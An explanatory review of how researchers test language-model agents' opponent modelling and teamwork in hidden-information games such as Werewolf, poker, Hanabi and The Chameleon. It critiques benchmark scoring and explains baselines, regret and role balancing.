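# Measuring opponent modelling and team collaboration in language-model agents through games

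## What the two abilities are and how the games work

In games with hidden information, such as poker, Werewolf and Hanabi, some players know facts that others do not. A player may not know an opponent's cards, a neighbour's secret role or even their own cards. Since 2023 researchers have used such games to test language-model agents. A language-model agent consists of a language model and the software around it, and it receives a game's observations as text and returns moves or messages. The tests concern two abilities, opponent modelling and team collaboration. In *LLMARENA*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) identified these as the abilities in which language models had the most room to improve.

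Opponent modelling means inferring another player's hidden role, knowledge, intentions or strategy, and using the inference to choose moves. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, describe the model as a function that takes some part of the observed history of play and returns a prediction about the other player, such as their next action, current goal or class of behaviour (e.g. "aggressive"). A player can use predicted actions in its own planning, or pick a ready-made strategy that works against the predicted class. The word "opponent" comes from early work on chess and similar contests, but the term is also used when the other player is a partner.

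Team collaboration means choosing moves and messages that work well with those of teammates. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) explains how this differs from beating an opponent. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player can compute an equilibrium strategy, from which neither side gains by deviating alone. That strategy guarantees a minimum result whatever the opponent does. Team games offer no such guarantee, because a strategy that is excellent with one partner can be useless with another.

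Hidden information makes both abilities necessary. Players have to use each other's moves as evidence of what they can't see. They can learn about a bettor's cards from a large bet, or about a voter's side from a vote, but only if they have some idea why the other player acted that way. Teammates usually hold different information, and they have to share it through limited messages or in public, where their opponents also receive it.

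### An agent's turn

A language model has no seat at a table, so a program called the game engine runs the match and turns it into text. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, document the loop for a nine-player version of Werewolf:

1. The engine, which alone stores the true roles, works out the phase of the game and whose turn it is.
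2. A second program assembles that player's view. It contains the public events (speeches, votes, deaths), the player's private observations, a list of who is alive, and the types of action now legal.
3. The model reads this text and writes a response, which holds a message to the table or a move. It may reason first, in text that the other players never see.
4. A parser converts the response into one of eight actions: speak, vote, nominate a night kill, check, save, poison, shoot or skip. A filter removes material that should not enter the game, such as leaked role information.
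5. A rule check compares the action with what the phase and the role allow. If the action is illegal or unreadable, the software substitutes a safe legal one where it can and records the failure.
6. The engine applies the action and sends out the resulting events, and the loop starts again.

Clocktower Radio's *How It Works* describes a system that offers the model only the actions valid at that moment, which prevents most illegal moves. Its designers also make each model write out several possible worlds (which player might hold which role) before acting, and they report that play improved markedly across all models after this change. They have the model compress the game's history into a short memory of fixed size to imitate human forgetfulness.

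The penalty for failing a rule check varies widely between games. *MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition with four games, each with its own penalty. In its three-player prisoner's dilemma, the engine replaced an invalid move with "cooperate" and play continued. In its version of Mafia, two invalid votes in a row removed the player from the game.

### One round of Werewolf

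Werewolf is a social-deduction game in which players have secret roles and try to uncover or conceal them by talking and voting. Under the rules that Gao and colleagues used, three of the nine players are wolves. The other six form the good side: a seer, who checks one player each night; a witch, who can save the night's victim or poison somebody; a hunter, who in some circumstances may shoot another player on dying; and three villagers without powers. The wolves know one another, but the good players don't know who else is on their side, so the game sets an informed minority against an uninformed majority. The good side wins by eliminating every wolf, and the wolves win once they equal the good side in number.

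A belief is the probability an agent gives to each possible hidden fact. In an invented game, players 2, 5 and 7 are wolves, player 4 is the seer and player 1 is a villager. Before the first night, player 1 knows only that three of the eight others are wolves, so it gives each of them a 3/8 chance of being a wolf. The seer also starts at 3/8 for each other player. Player 2 knows who the wolves are but not which of the six good players is the seer, so it gives each of those six a 1/6 chance.

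At night the wolves confer in private and choose player 8 as their victim. The seer checks player 5 and learns that 5 is a wolf. The witch sees who the victim is and decides not to use her potions, while player 1 learns nothing.

In the morning the engine announces that player 8 is dead, and the living players speak in turn. Player 4, the real seer, reveals its role and accuses player 5. Player 7, a wolf, then claims to be the seer and calls player 4 a wolf. Player 4 has checked only one player but can now be sure that players 5 and 7 are both wolves, because only a liar would claim its role and a good player has little reason to lie about it. The wolves now know that player 4 is the seer and that they should kill it tonight.

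The villager has the hardest job. Suppose player 1 finds the two claims equally believable, and assumes that one of them is true and that the wolves did not kill one of their own. If player 4 is the seer, player 5 is certainly a wolf. If player 7 is the seer, player 4 is a wolf and the remaining two wolves are among five other players, so player 5 is a wolf with probability 0.4. Averaging the two cases gives a probability of 0.7 that player 5 is a wolf. The probability for each claimant is only 0.5, so player 5 is the better vote, even though it may not have spoken yet.

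That calculation treats each player as wolf or not wolf. Gao and colleagues instead keep a probability for every role, because a single claim can make two roles more likely. When a player claims to be the seer, the probability that it is the seer rises, and so does the probability that it is a wolf bluffing.

The vote is public, so players can use it as evidence the next day, for example by asking who tried to protect player 5. A clever wolf will anticipate this, so player 2 may well vote against its own teammate to look innocent.

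### The other games

*A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* (Feng, Dou and colleagues, 2024) divides games into those where players mainly make choices and those where they mainly talk. Werewolf and the many games like it belong to the second group.

Werewolf is based on Mafia. *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)* (Brand, 2026) credits Dimitry Davidoff with creating Mafia in 1986. The mafiosi know one another, the villagers know only their own roles, and a detective has the same role as the seer in Werewolf.

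In Avalon, a good majority and an evil minority compete over a series of quests, and the first side to win three wins the game. *AVCORP* (2026) uses a simplified version in which two evil players know everyone's side and three good players know only their own. Fuller versions give players on the same side different information, as in the role prompts of *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026). Merlin is good and knows who the evil players are, but he must hide this because the evil Assassin gets to guess his identity if the good side wins three quests. Percival, also good, sees two candidates for Merlin, one of whom may be the evil Morgana. Mordred is an evil player whom Merlin cannot identify, and Oberon is evil but does not know his own teammates.

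Among Us takes place on a spaceship. Most players are crewmates with tasks to finish, and a few are impostors who try to kill the crewmates without giving themselves away. *AMONGAGENTS* (Chi, Mao and Tang, 2024) presents a text version of the game. Roles are hidden, and players generally perceive only what happens in their own room, so they can't see where everybody else has been. When someone reports a body, the survivors meet to talk and vote.

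In Undercover, the secret is a word. Chen and colleagues gave four of five players the same word and the fifth, the undercover player, a similar one. The players describe their words and then vote on who has the different word. A description can help the undercover player blend in if it is too exact, or look suspicious if it is too vague.

Codenames has two teams of two. Each team's spymaster knows which words on the board belong to which team and gives a one-word clue with a number. The spymaster's partner, called the operative, sees the same words but not which team they belong to. In one game logged in *MINDGAMES*, the red spymaster gave the clue "metal 3". The operative picked "brass" and "plant", both correct, and then failed to produce a valid guess, which ended the turn.

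Hanabi is a cooperative game in which two to five players try to build five coloured stacks of cards in order from 1 to 5. Each player sees every hand except its own. A hint names a colour or a number and points to all the matching cards in one partner's hand. Each hint uses up one of eight shared tokens, which players regain mainly by discarding cards. There are too few hints to describe every card that matters, so players have to infer more from a hint than its literal meaning. Bard and colleagues describe a player who is told only that one of its cards is red. The player can still guess that the card is playable now, since its partner would otherwise have had little reason to use a token on it.

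In Colonel Blotto, two players compete without talking. In the *MINDGAMES* version, each player divides 20 units among three fields each round, for up to nine rounds, and whoever has more units on a field wins it. Neither player sees the other's allocation until both have committed. Poker also has hidden information, in the form of private cards.

In Blood on the Clocktower, a Demon and its minions play against a larger good team. The Demon and minions know one another in all but the smallest games. Every player has a different role with its own power, and dead players can keep talking. Unusually, the game itself can mislead players. A drunk or poisoned player may receive false information, and one player who is not a Demon registers as one to the Fortune Teller.

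### Best response, regret, self-play and cross-play

Colonel Blotto is simple enough to show the value of using a model of an opponent. Suppose the opponent puts 7, 7 and 6 units on the three fields every time. Playing 8, 8 and 4 then wins two of the three fields, which wins the round. This is a best response, the strategy that earns the most against a given set of other players. The same allocation would lose to an opponent who played 9, 9 and 2.

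Regret is the reward an agent loses by not playing the best response. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0, an agent that copies the 7, 7, 6 opponent for nine rounds draws every round and scores 0. The best response would have won all nine, so the agent's regret is 9.

If asked before each round what the opponent will do, the copying agent might correctly answer "7, 7 and 6" every time, yet gain nothing because it doesn't move its units in response. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the ability to predict another player literal theory of mind and the ability to adapt to that player functional theory of mind. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, uses the term "knowing-doing gap" for cases where a model has the first ability without the second. Testers usually assume that people will use a prediction to choose their next move, but Riemer and colleagues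 warn against assuming the same of language models.

In team games, results also depend on who the other players are. In self-play, all players, or all members of a team, are copies of one model. Cross-play mixes different models or agents, including partners that have not played together before. Results can differ greatly between the two, because copies that train together may settle on private conventions. For example, two copies of a Hanabi player might come to treat "this card is red" as an instruction to discard the oldest card. This works between the copies but fails with a new partner, because nothing in the rules suggests that reading. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) presents a training method that uses a game's symmetries, such as the fact that no colour in Hanabi is special, to steer agents away from arbitrary conventions.

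*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game. On one kitchen layout, agents trained by self-play averaged 154 points with their usual partners but −55 with agents from a separate run of the same training. Claude Fable 5.1, a newer model from Anthropic, wrote programs to play the game. On the same layout, these programs averaged 134 points both with copies of themselves and with programs from other runs.

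### Other minds, or something simpler

Theory of mind, in the ordinary sense, is reasoning about other people's perspectives, beliefs and intentions to explain and predict what they do. Bard and colleagues give the example of a driver who comes up behind a row of stopped cars and infers that there is a pedestrian ahead, without seeing one, because the other drivers have stopped. Bard and colleagues suspect that people learn Hanabi in a similar way, since even beginners will confidently play a card they can only partly identify, trusting that a partner had a reason to point at it.

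Researchers disagree about whether a language model that plays well is modelling the other players at all. The argument began with written tests. In a false-belief task, a character in a story believes something the reader knows is untrue, and the test-taker must say what the character will think or do. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models beat chance on such tasks and that larger ones did better. It also describes a reply from Tomer Ullman, who in 2023 made small changes to the stories and found many cases where GPT-3.5 passed the original but failed the altered version. Those models are old now, but the objection still applies because a right answer in a game can also come from a familiar pattern.

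Optimal play can even come from a procedure in which no player tries to read another. Brand worked out such a procedure for Mafia with one mafioso and one detective. The players use cryptography to publish messages that nobody can trace to a sender. In one of these messages, the detective hides a randomly ordered list of all the other players. The list is split into pieces so that the group can uncover the names only by working together, one name at a time. Each day the group votes out the next surviving player on the list. At night the detective checks players, starting from the other end of the list, and on finding the mafioso publishes the name with a signature that the mafioso cannot forge. The mafioso does best to behave like a villager by day and kill at random by night. Brand proves that neither side can improve on its strategy while the other sticks to its own.

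Riemer and colleagues don't see this as a problem. They argue that an agent could predict another perfectly from a cue that merely happens to track the other's real reasons, and that if it then adapts well, it makes no practical difference whether it holds an explicit model of a mind. That seems right as long as the cue holds, but the agent may do worse when circumstances change or when it has to find out the facts it needs. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) compared people with o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, at persuading a target to make a particular choice. o3 did better than the people when the experimenters revealed what the target knew and wanted, but worse when the persuader had to find that out through conversation.

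Mittal (2026), in *Triadic Werewolf*, suspects that ordinary Werewolf hides this weakness, because every cue points towards a single hidden side and a model that is good with language can score well without working out what anyone wants. Mittal therefore adds a third party, the Jester, who wins by being voted out. An agent that has learned only to associate shifty talk with wolves will vote to remove the Jester, which helps the Jester win.

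## Choosing a game that requires the ability

A game can involve hidden information and other players without rewarding reasoning about them. One way to check is to work out how well a player without the ability being measured would do. If that player would do about as well as any other, neither a good score nor a bad one is evidence about the ability. Few benchmarks include this check, but readers can often do it themselves from the published rules, prompts and raw scores.

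### What LLMArena measured

The claim that opponent modelling and team collaboration are the weak points of language models comes from LLMArena, a benchmark Chen and colleagues released in February 2024. They tested 14 models, from Vicuna-7B up to GPT-4, on seven games and listed the abilities each game was meant to test. Tic-tac-toe and Connect Four were meant to test planning and spatial reasoning. Four games were meant to test opponent modelling, among other things: two-player Texas Hold'em, Undercover, a sealed-bid auction called Bid, and Bargain, in which two players divide a pool of items they value differently. Undercover and Hanabi were meant to test team collaboration.

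For each game, Chen and colleagues set GPT-4's score to 100 and expressed every other model's score as a percentage of it. All 14 models together averaged lowest in Bid (61.44) and Hanabi (68.28), compared with 79.16 across all seven games. They concluded that numerical reasoning, opponent modelling and team collaboration were significant challenges for language models.

These averages don't support that conclusion. They measure each model's score relative to GPT-4's, and GPT-4 would get 100 even in a game it played terribly. The seven games also use different units. Four use TrueSkill, a rating computed from match results that starts at 25 for everyone. A model that loses a lot might drop to 19 or 20, which is still most of GPT-4's rating. Bid and Hanabi use the average reward, which can fall to zero. As a result, even the worst model in each of the four TrueSkill games scored above 61.44,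 the average for Bid. Poor opponent modelling should also have lowered scores in the other games that need it, but two of those, Bargain (89.76) and Texas Hold'em (88.74), have the highest averages of the seven.

The raw scores, in an appendix, are more informative. In Undercover, the model under test played the undercover role 100 times against four copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo, and won by surviving two rounds of voting. GPT-4's score of 100 represents 27 wins, and the weakest model won 13. If each vote had removed a player at random, the undercover player would have survived both rounds 60% of the time (4/5 × 3/4), so every model did badly, including GPT-4. In Hanabi, GPT-4's 100 represents an average reward of 0.45. The rules in the prompt allow up to 10 points, so if the reward is in points per game, the best pair of players averaged less than half a point. In Bid, GPT-4 earned 0.70 per auction,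 which is hard to interpret without the range of the valuations.

The appendix also has some apparent errors. It lists Qwen-72B at 40.0 in Hanabi, where the scaled score implies 0.40, and gives Qwen-14B 17 wins in Undercover, where its scaled score implies 24. The Undercover figure matters because Chen and colleagues find it surprising that Qwen-14B beat the much larger Qwen-72B by 26 points in this game. Qwen-72B also had 17 wins, so the two models tied if the appendix is right.

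Chen and colleagues tested opponent modelling more directly. In Undercover, they asked seven models to guess the other players' secret words at the voting stage. GPT-4 guessed at least one other player's word in 80% of cases and all of them in 20%. The figures were 86% and 6% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, and 2% and 0% for Qwen-14B. The 80% is weak evidence of skill, because all the players except the undercover one hold the same word, and a majority player can get at least one right by repeating its own. The gap between GPT-4's two figures is also odd, since an undercover player who works out one of the other words and remembers the rules has worked out all four. Some of the failures to guess every word may therefore come from forgetting a rule rather than misreading a player. Better evidence of opponent modelling is that only GPT-4 worked out when it was the undercover player. In one game it held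 "kangaroo" while the others described a desert animal with humps, and it concluded that it was the odd one out.

The Hanabi analysis counted how often the seven models hinted, discarded and played cards. Most models hinted a lot, rarely discarded, and then played cards they knew too little about. Without enough discards, they ran short of hint tokens, and the games failed. This could be poor teamwork, but a player that merely manages tokens badly would produce the same counts as one that doesn't understand its partner.

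A more basic problem is that the published prompts for two of the opponent-modelling games give the model almost nothing from which to learn about its particular opponent. The Bid prompt contains the rules and the model's own valuation, but not the other player's earlier bids. The hold'em prompt lists the model's cards, the shared cards, its own chips and the legal actions, but not the opponent's bets. In either game, the model could still reason about what a sensible opponent would do. Undercover has a similar problem as a test of teamwork, because the model under test is the lone undercover player and has no teammates.

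The models of 2024 may well have been poor at both opponent modelling and team collaboration, but LLMArena's averages are not a reason to think so.

### An auction in which the opponent hardly matters

Bid seems to test how well a player can guess what its opponent will do. Two players each receive a private valuation of an item and submit one secret bid. The higher bidder wins and earns its valuation minus its bid. A lower bid makes a win more profitable but less likely, and how much less likely depends on how the opponent bids.

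Suppose each valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, as in the textbook version. The opponent bids a fixed fraction a of its valuation w, so its bid is a × w. A player with valuation v chooses a bid b.

1. The player wins if a × w is less than b, that is, if w is less than b/a. As long as b is no larger than a, the probability of this is b/a.
2. A win earns v − b, so the expected profit is (v − b) × b/a.
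3. The fraction a only divides the whole expression. It changes how much the player can expect to earn but not which bid earns the most.
4. The product (v − b) × b is largest when b = v/2.
5. Since v is at most 1, this bid is at most 1/2. Step 1 therefore holds for every v if a is at least 1/2.

The best reply is v/2 whether the opponent bids half its valuation, three quarters of it or all of it. A player who knows this formula but has never thought about the opponent does as well as one who knows exactly what fraction of its valuation the opponent bids.

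The opponent's habits start to affect the best bid when it bids less than half its valuation. If it bids a quarter, it never goes above 0.25, so a player with a valuation of 0.8 can bid just over 0.25, win for certain and earn about 0.55. Bidding v/2 would earn 0.40. But the models that Chen and colleagues tested mostly bid too high. When seven of them played against copies of themselves, their median bids were on average 52% above v/2, or about 0.76 of the valuation. Against another bidder of that kind, bidding 0.76v instead of v/2 gives up about 27% of the expected profit (0.76 × 0.24 is 0.18, against a maximum of 0.25). This weakness reflects miscalculation or caution about losing. Under these assumptions, a better model of the opponent would not have changed the right bid.

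### How much a game rewards adaptation

Riemer and colleagues offer a general version of this check. The tester draws two opponents, A and B, at random from the population they intend to use, finds the best response to A, plays it against B, and records the regret per round. The average over many draws measures how much reward an agent loses by preparing for the wrong opponent. If it is close to zero, telling opponents apart hardly improves an agent's score in that game.

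They apply the measure to rock-paper-scissors, where they also tested several models' ability to adapt. The population consists of one opponent who always plays rock, one who always plays paper and one who always plays scissors. A win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If A always plays rock, the best response is paper.

- If B also plays rock, paper wins and the regret is 0.
- If B plays paper, paper ties when scissors would have won, so the regret is 1.
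- If B plays scissors, paper loses when rock would have won, so the regret is 2.

The average is (0 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1.0 per round, and by symmetry it is the same for every choice of opponent A. This is large for a game where the best possible result is 1. In Bid, when opponents bid half their valuation or more, the measure is zero because the best response to A is also the best response to B.

The result depends on the population of opponents as much as on the game. Even Colonel Blotto, which seems to be all about anticipating the opponent, may not require it if the tester uses too few opponents. If one opponent always plays 7, 7 and 6 and the only other always plays 9, 9 and 2, then 10, 10 and 0 beats both. The regret also depends on which best response the tester picks, since 8, 8 and 4 is an equally good response to the first opponent but loses to the second. A safer calculation compares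 the score of the best single strategy against the whole population with the score from playing the best response to each opponent. The difference is also 1.0 in rock-paper-scissors, and it is zero in the Blotto example.

If every opponent or partner behaves in the same way, A and B are always identical and the measure is zero by construction. This was true of LLMArena's Undercover, where GPT-3.5-Turbo filled the other four seats in every game, and of Hanabi, where each model's partner was always a copy of itself. Players still had to infer hidden facts, such as a word or a card, from what others did, but they didn't have to work out what kind of player they were facing. A game with a measure of zero therefore can't test adaptation to different players, though it may still test other kinds of opponent modelling.

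A game tests inference about hidden facts only if the right move depends on those facts. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) computed near-equilibrium strategies for five small two-player games and checked whether the chosen action changes with the player's situation when the legal moves stay the same. It does in Kuhn poker and Leduc poker, two miniature versions of poker. In Dark Hex on a 2×2 board, where players cannot see each other's stones, it never changed in the cases they could test, so an agent that ignores everything it observes may still play perfectly.

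The games also differ in how easily an agent can choose well by luck. Kingston and colleagues asked each agent what it believed about the opponent's hidden state and worked out which actions were best given that belief. A random action was among the best about half the time in Kuhn poker and Dark Hex, but only 12% of the time in Liar's Dice, a bidding game about concealed dice. Choosing one of the best actions in Liar's Dice is therefore better evidence that the agent used its belief.

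### Winning at poker without a model of the opponent

Poker is the best-known game of reading other people, but it fails the check. In two-player poker, an equilibrium strategy guarantees that a player will at least break even on average if the players alternate seats. The player can follow this strategy without paying attention to how the opponent plays.

In rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium player picks each move a third of the time and breaks even on average against everybody, including an opponent who always plays rock. But poker has moves that are plain mistakes, such as folding a hand that cannot lose. An opponent who makes these mistakes loses money to the equilibrium player, even if that player doesn't notice them.

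*Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) gives figures for Kuhn poker, a two-player game with a three-card deck of a king, a queen and a jack. Each player puts in a dollar, receives one card and may bet one more dollar. Ganzfried created 100 opponents with randomly chosen strategies. On average they took each available action half the time, so a typical opponent would often fold a king, the best card in the deck. The table gives the earnings of a player in the first seat.

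| Player in the first seat | Average earnings per hand |
|---|---|
| Equilibrium strategy against an equilibrium opponent | −$0.056 |
| Best equilibrium strategy against the random opponents | $0.173 |
| Four opponent-modelling programs, after 3,000 hands | $0.537 to $0.573 |
| Best response to each opponent | $0.576 |

The equilibrium player wins comfortably without modelling its opponent, but it collects less than a third of the available money. Even that share is slightly inflated, because Kuhn poker has many equilibrium strategies for the first seat and Ganzfried picked the one that did best against each opponent. The programs that learn the opponent's habits collect almost all of the available money. The evidence of opponent modelling is therefore the difference between $0.173 and $0.573, which a tester will miss by recording only that the agent won.

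Programs have done well at real poker by playing equilibrium strategies. According to *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026), they have essentially solved two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes and have beaten professionals at the no-limit version. One of them, Libratus, also adapted somewhat to its opponents. Between sessions of a 120,000-hand match, it computed new responses to the bet sizes they had used most.

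Trying to exploit an opponent also carries a risk, because the model of the opponent may be wrong. *Poker Arena* (2026) credits Ganzfried and Sandholm with formalising this trade-off in 2015. *StratFormer* (2026) presents a program that tries to recognise and exploit an opponent's habits, and compares its earnings with those of an equilibrium strategy on identical deals. The program earned 0.173 more per hand than the equilibrium strategy against a wildly aggressive opponent and 0.139 more against a very passive one. It earned 0.050 less against an equilibrium player, who has no bad habits to exploit, and 0.171 less against one who called too often. Another program, *AlphaExploitem* (2026), learns from the history of many hands and reportedly gains against weak players while remaining competitive with equilibrium strategies.

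To test opponent modelling with poker, a researcher needs opponents with large, known faults and has to look for a change in play. Kingston and colleagues used one such opponent, which always bets, and three more capable ones. They checked whether three small open models got closer to the best response as they played more hands, but all 30 readings were indeterminate.

The largest poker test of language models is well designed for this purpose, but its headline results are reported in a form that can't isolate the ability. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had ten models available in February 2026 play 900,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em, split into episodes of 100 hands. Within an episode, a model could read the full history, and after each hand it saw the opponent's private cards even if someone had folded. This gave models far more evidence about their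 opponents than LLMArena did. Their instructions were to play the equilibrium strategy by default and to deviate only to exploit the opponent.

GPT-5.2 came first, winning 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets), and GPT-5 mini came last, losing 94.9. But a model could rank first by following the first half of the instruction and ignoring the second. Grok 4 finished third because of huge wins against some opponents, yet had a winning record in only three of nine pairings. An agent that exploits weak players would produce this pattern, but so would one with a fixed aggressive style that weak players handle badly. Comparing the first and last hands of each episode, or removing the history, would help distinguish these explanations.

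Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) also lists adaptation to other models among its aims, but its published results don't show whether any model adapted. The 17 models played each other at a ten-seat table, and the results are skill ratings and descriptions of style, such as how often a model bets or folds. Models with very different styles did well, but a style is an average over hands, so it can't show whether a model changed its play in response to its opponents. With ten players, there is also no equilibrium guarantee to serve as a baseline.

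The results of Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues show that the choice of game matters. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was at the top in both chess and Werewolf but lost money at poker, where seven of the other models finished above it. A test of "strategic reasoning" that used only poker would therefore have ranked it lower than a test that used only chess or Werewolf.

### Cattle Trade and The Chameleon

Two newer studies come with a player who lacks the ability, which makes their results easier to interpret.

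*Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) adapts a card game in which four players collect sets of four animals over 50 to 60 turns. Players buy animals at auction or challenge an opponent who owns a kind of animal they also own. The challenger offers money cards face down, some of which may be worth nothing. The opponent can accept the money unseen and hand over the animal, or make a hidden counter-offer, in which case the higher total wins. Good play depends on estimating whether an offer is a bluff and how much money the others have left, since bluffing with only worthless cards is much safer against an opponent who has no money.

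The study included 242 games played by seven inexpensive models and three simple rule-based programs. One program, TrackerAgent, keeps count of every card and payment it has seen, estimates each opponent's wealth and bids just above what the opponent can afford. It ranked above every model except Gemini 3 Flash, which won 72.9% of its games in the main comparison, against 53.6% for TrackerAgent. Gemini 3 Flash seems to have taken account of its opponents, since the game logs show it bluffing with worthless cards against bankrupt players and making large offers to rich ones.

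Another of the programs, SetRaceAgent, chases complete sets of animals and takes little account of anyone else's position, yet it ranked above five of the seven models. Its rating was only slightly below TrackerAgent's, and the margins of error overlap. Most of the models were therefore losing to a player with hardly any opponent modelling, so their losses are not good evidence that they failed to track their opponents. Their recorded mistakes fit this reading. Some bid more than they owned, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite once challenged for a goose with no money. Müller and Müller note that they used cheap models at a low reasoning setting, so stronger models may not make these errors. Cattle Trade is a useful measure of how well a model reads its opponents only once the model has stopped making them.

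The Chameleon comes closer to isolating the ability. Four players see a list of 16 words, and all but one of them, the chameleon, know which word is the secret one. Each player in turn gives a one-word clue, and then everyone votes on who the chameleon is. The chameleon wins if the vote picks someone else, or by guessing the secret word after being caught. The other three have to give clues that show one another they know the word without revealing it to the chameleon, who has the same list. To do this, they have to predict what someone who doesn't know the word will infer from each clue.

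Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025), in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, calculated a baseline win rate for the three non-chameleons if they don't try. If they all give meaningless clues and agree in advance to vote for the first player, they catch the chameleon a quarter of the time. The chameleon then has a 1/16 chance of guessing the word, so the three win with probability 1/4 × 15/16, or about 23%. Random votes would catch the chameleon just as often.

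None of the six models tested came near it. Against a chameleon played by GPT-5, teams of three won between 0 and 6 games out of 100. They were often good at catching the chameleon, which is the part of the game that resembles Werewolf. Three copies of GPT-5 caught it in 64% of games but lost all of those games because the chameleon guessed the word. In a separate analysis with GPT-4.1, the chameleon could find the word from the first player's clue alone about 85% of the time. A benchmark that scored only the vote would have ranked GPT-5 first of the six.

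The cause of this failure is less certain. The models may be bad at predicting what a listener can infer, or able to predict it but in the habit of giving helpful clues. Karabag and colleagues have some evidence for habit. When they told Llama 3.1 70B to be cryptic, the chameleon's rate of correct guesses fell from 86% to 68%. When they instead shifted the model's internal activations in a direction associated with concealment, it fell to 48%. But the vaguer clues also made it harder for the players to recognise one another, and they caught the chameleon half as often. Their wins rose only from 6 to 11 in 100, so even the altered model would have done better by saying nothing useful.

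The table lists what a player is meant to infer in each game and how well a player can do without inferring it. Most of these games are old and widely discussed, so a model may also have memorised how to play them. Some researchers generate new games for this reason.

| Game | What a player has to infer | What is possible without the inference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed-bid auction | How much the other player will bid | The best possible result, if opponents bid a fixed fraction of at least half their valuation | Median bids averaged 52% above v/2 (Chen and colleagues) |
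| Rock-paper-scissors against fixed-action opponents | The opponent's next move | Breaking even | Preparing for a random opponent costs 1.0 per round (Riemer and colleagues) |
| Two-player poker | The opponent's cards and habits | Breaking even or better, with an equilibrium strategy | In Kuhn poker, $0.173 a hand without a model of the opponent and up to $0.573 with one (Ganzfried) |
| Undercover | The other players' word, and so whether one is the odd one out | 60% survival, if votes are random | GPT-4 won 27 of 100 games as the undercover player (Chen and colleagues) |
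| Hanabi | Why a partner chose a particular hint | Playing only the cards that hints fully identify | Best average reward 0.45 (Chen and colleagues) |
| Werewolf | Who is on which side, from claims and votes | Possibly a good score from verbal cues alone | Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Gemini 3 Flash Preview rated highest (Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues) |
| Cattle Trade | Opponents' remaining money, and whether an offer is a bluff | Ranking above five of seven models, by collecting sets | A program that tracks opponents' money ranked above six of seven models (Müller and Müller) |
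| The Chameleon | Who doesn't know the word, and what a clue will reveal to them | 23% wins | 0–6% wins against a GPT-5 chameleon (Karabag and colleagues) |

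## Running the matches and reading win rates and ratings

After choosing a game, a tester has to decide who the agent plays with and against, which roles it gets and how many games to run. These choices can change a win rate by more than the difference between two models, so anyone judging a published ranking should check them first.

### Who fills the other seats

The option that needs the fewest games is a fixed baseline, where one model fills every other seat in every game, as GPT-3.5-Turbo did in LLMArena's version of Undercover. New agents can be compared with earlier ones without replaying old games, because they all face the same model. But an agent can do well by exploiting patterns in that model's play, and once most agents beat it easily, the scores no longer distinguish them.

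In self-play, copies of the agent fill all the seats. This is useful for studying a game, since any difference between the sides' results must come from the rules or from how well the model plays each role. But it works poorly for comparing models. In a two-team game one copy loses whenever another wins, so if a model gets better at both lying and catching liars, its win rates may not change.

In a mixed pool, different models play each other. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) ran ten models through 22 social games this way. In its six hidden-role games, one model fills every seat on a team and a different model fills the other team. The two models in each pair play each side equally often. Filling a team with copies of one model avoids having to decide which teammate deserves the credit, but it doesn't test whether a model can work with unfamiliar teammates.

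When different models play in the same match, a bad player can lower everyone's score and look no worse than the others. To address this, Shoresh, Kraus and Loewenstein (2026), in *Communicate-Predict-Act*, also compare scores across "parallel games", in which two agents play the same type of game, at the same size and against identical opponents, but in separate matches.

Results from a pool of agents hold only for that pool. In the poker tournament that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran, GPT-5 mini finished last by a wide margin, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 55% against Gemini 3 Flash Preview. In a pool with more Gemini models and fewer others, it might not have come last.

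People are the natural standard for social skill, but they are expensive opponents. Shoresh and colleagues add that people change during an experiment, and that measuring them can affect how they behave. *CaM-Wolf* (2026) reports a trained Werewolf agent's games against human players as well as the usual games between agents. A cheaper alternative is to record skilled people playing each other and compare a model's decisions with theirs.

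### Balancing roles and luck

The two sides of a hidden-role game rarely have equal chances of winning. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues measured the imbalance in eight-player Werewolf by having Gemini 3 Pro Preview play all eight seats in 500 games under each set of rules. Under standard rules, the village won 73.4% of games. The seer could reveal itself on the first day, and the doctor could then protect it every night. They then made four changes: the doctor could not save itself, the doctor could not save the same player two nights in a row, tied votes eliminated nobody, and the order of speaking and voting rotated. With these changes, the village won 56.7% of games.

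*CaM-Wolf* found the opposite imbalance, with the wolves winning far more often whichever model or prompting method the agents used. Werewolf has no standard win rate for either side, so a tester has to measure it for the rules and models being used.

A game that favours one side can still be used to compare agents if every agent plays each role as often as the others do. Suppose an agent wins 90% of its games as a wolf and 40% on the good side. If it is a wolf in a third of its games, it wins 57% overall. If it is a wolf in half of them, it wins 65% without playing any better.

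Mirrored games are one way to enforce this balance. Clocktower Radio plays every match as two games with the same roles, and the models swap teams for the second. If the set-up favours the evil team, both models benefit once. The software also shuffles turn order at the start of each phase. In poker, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had each pair of models play a sequence of 100 deals, then replay it with the seats and cards swapped, so that neither could finish ahead just by getting better cards.

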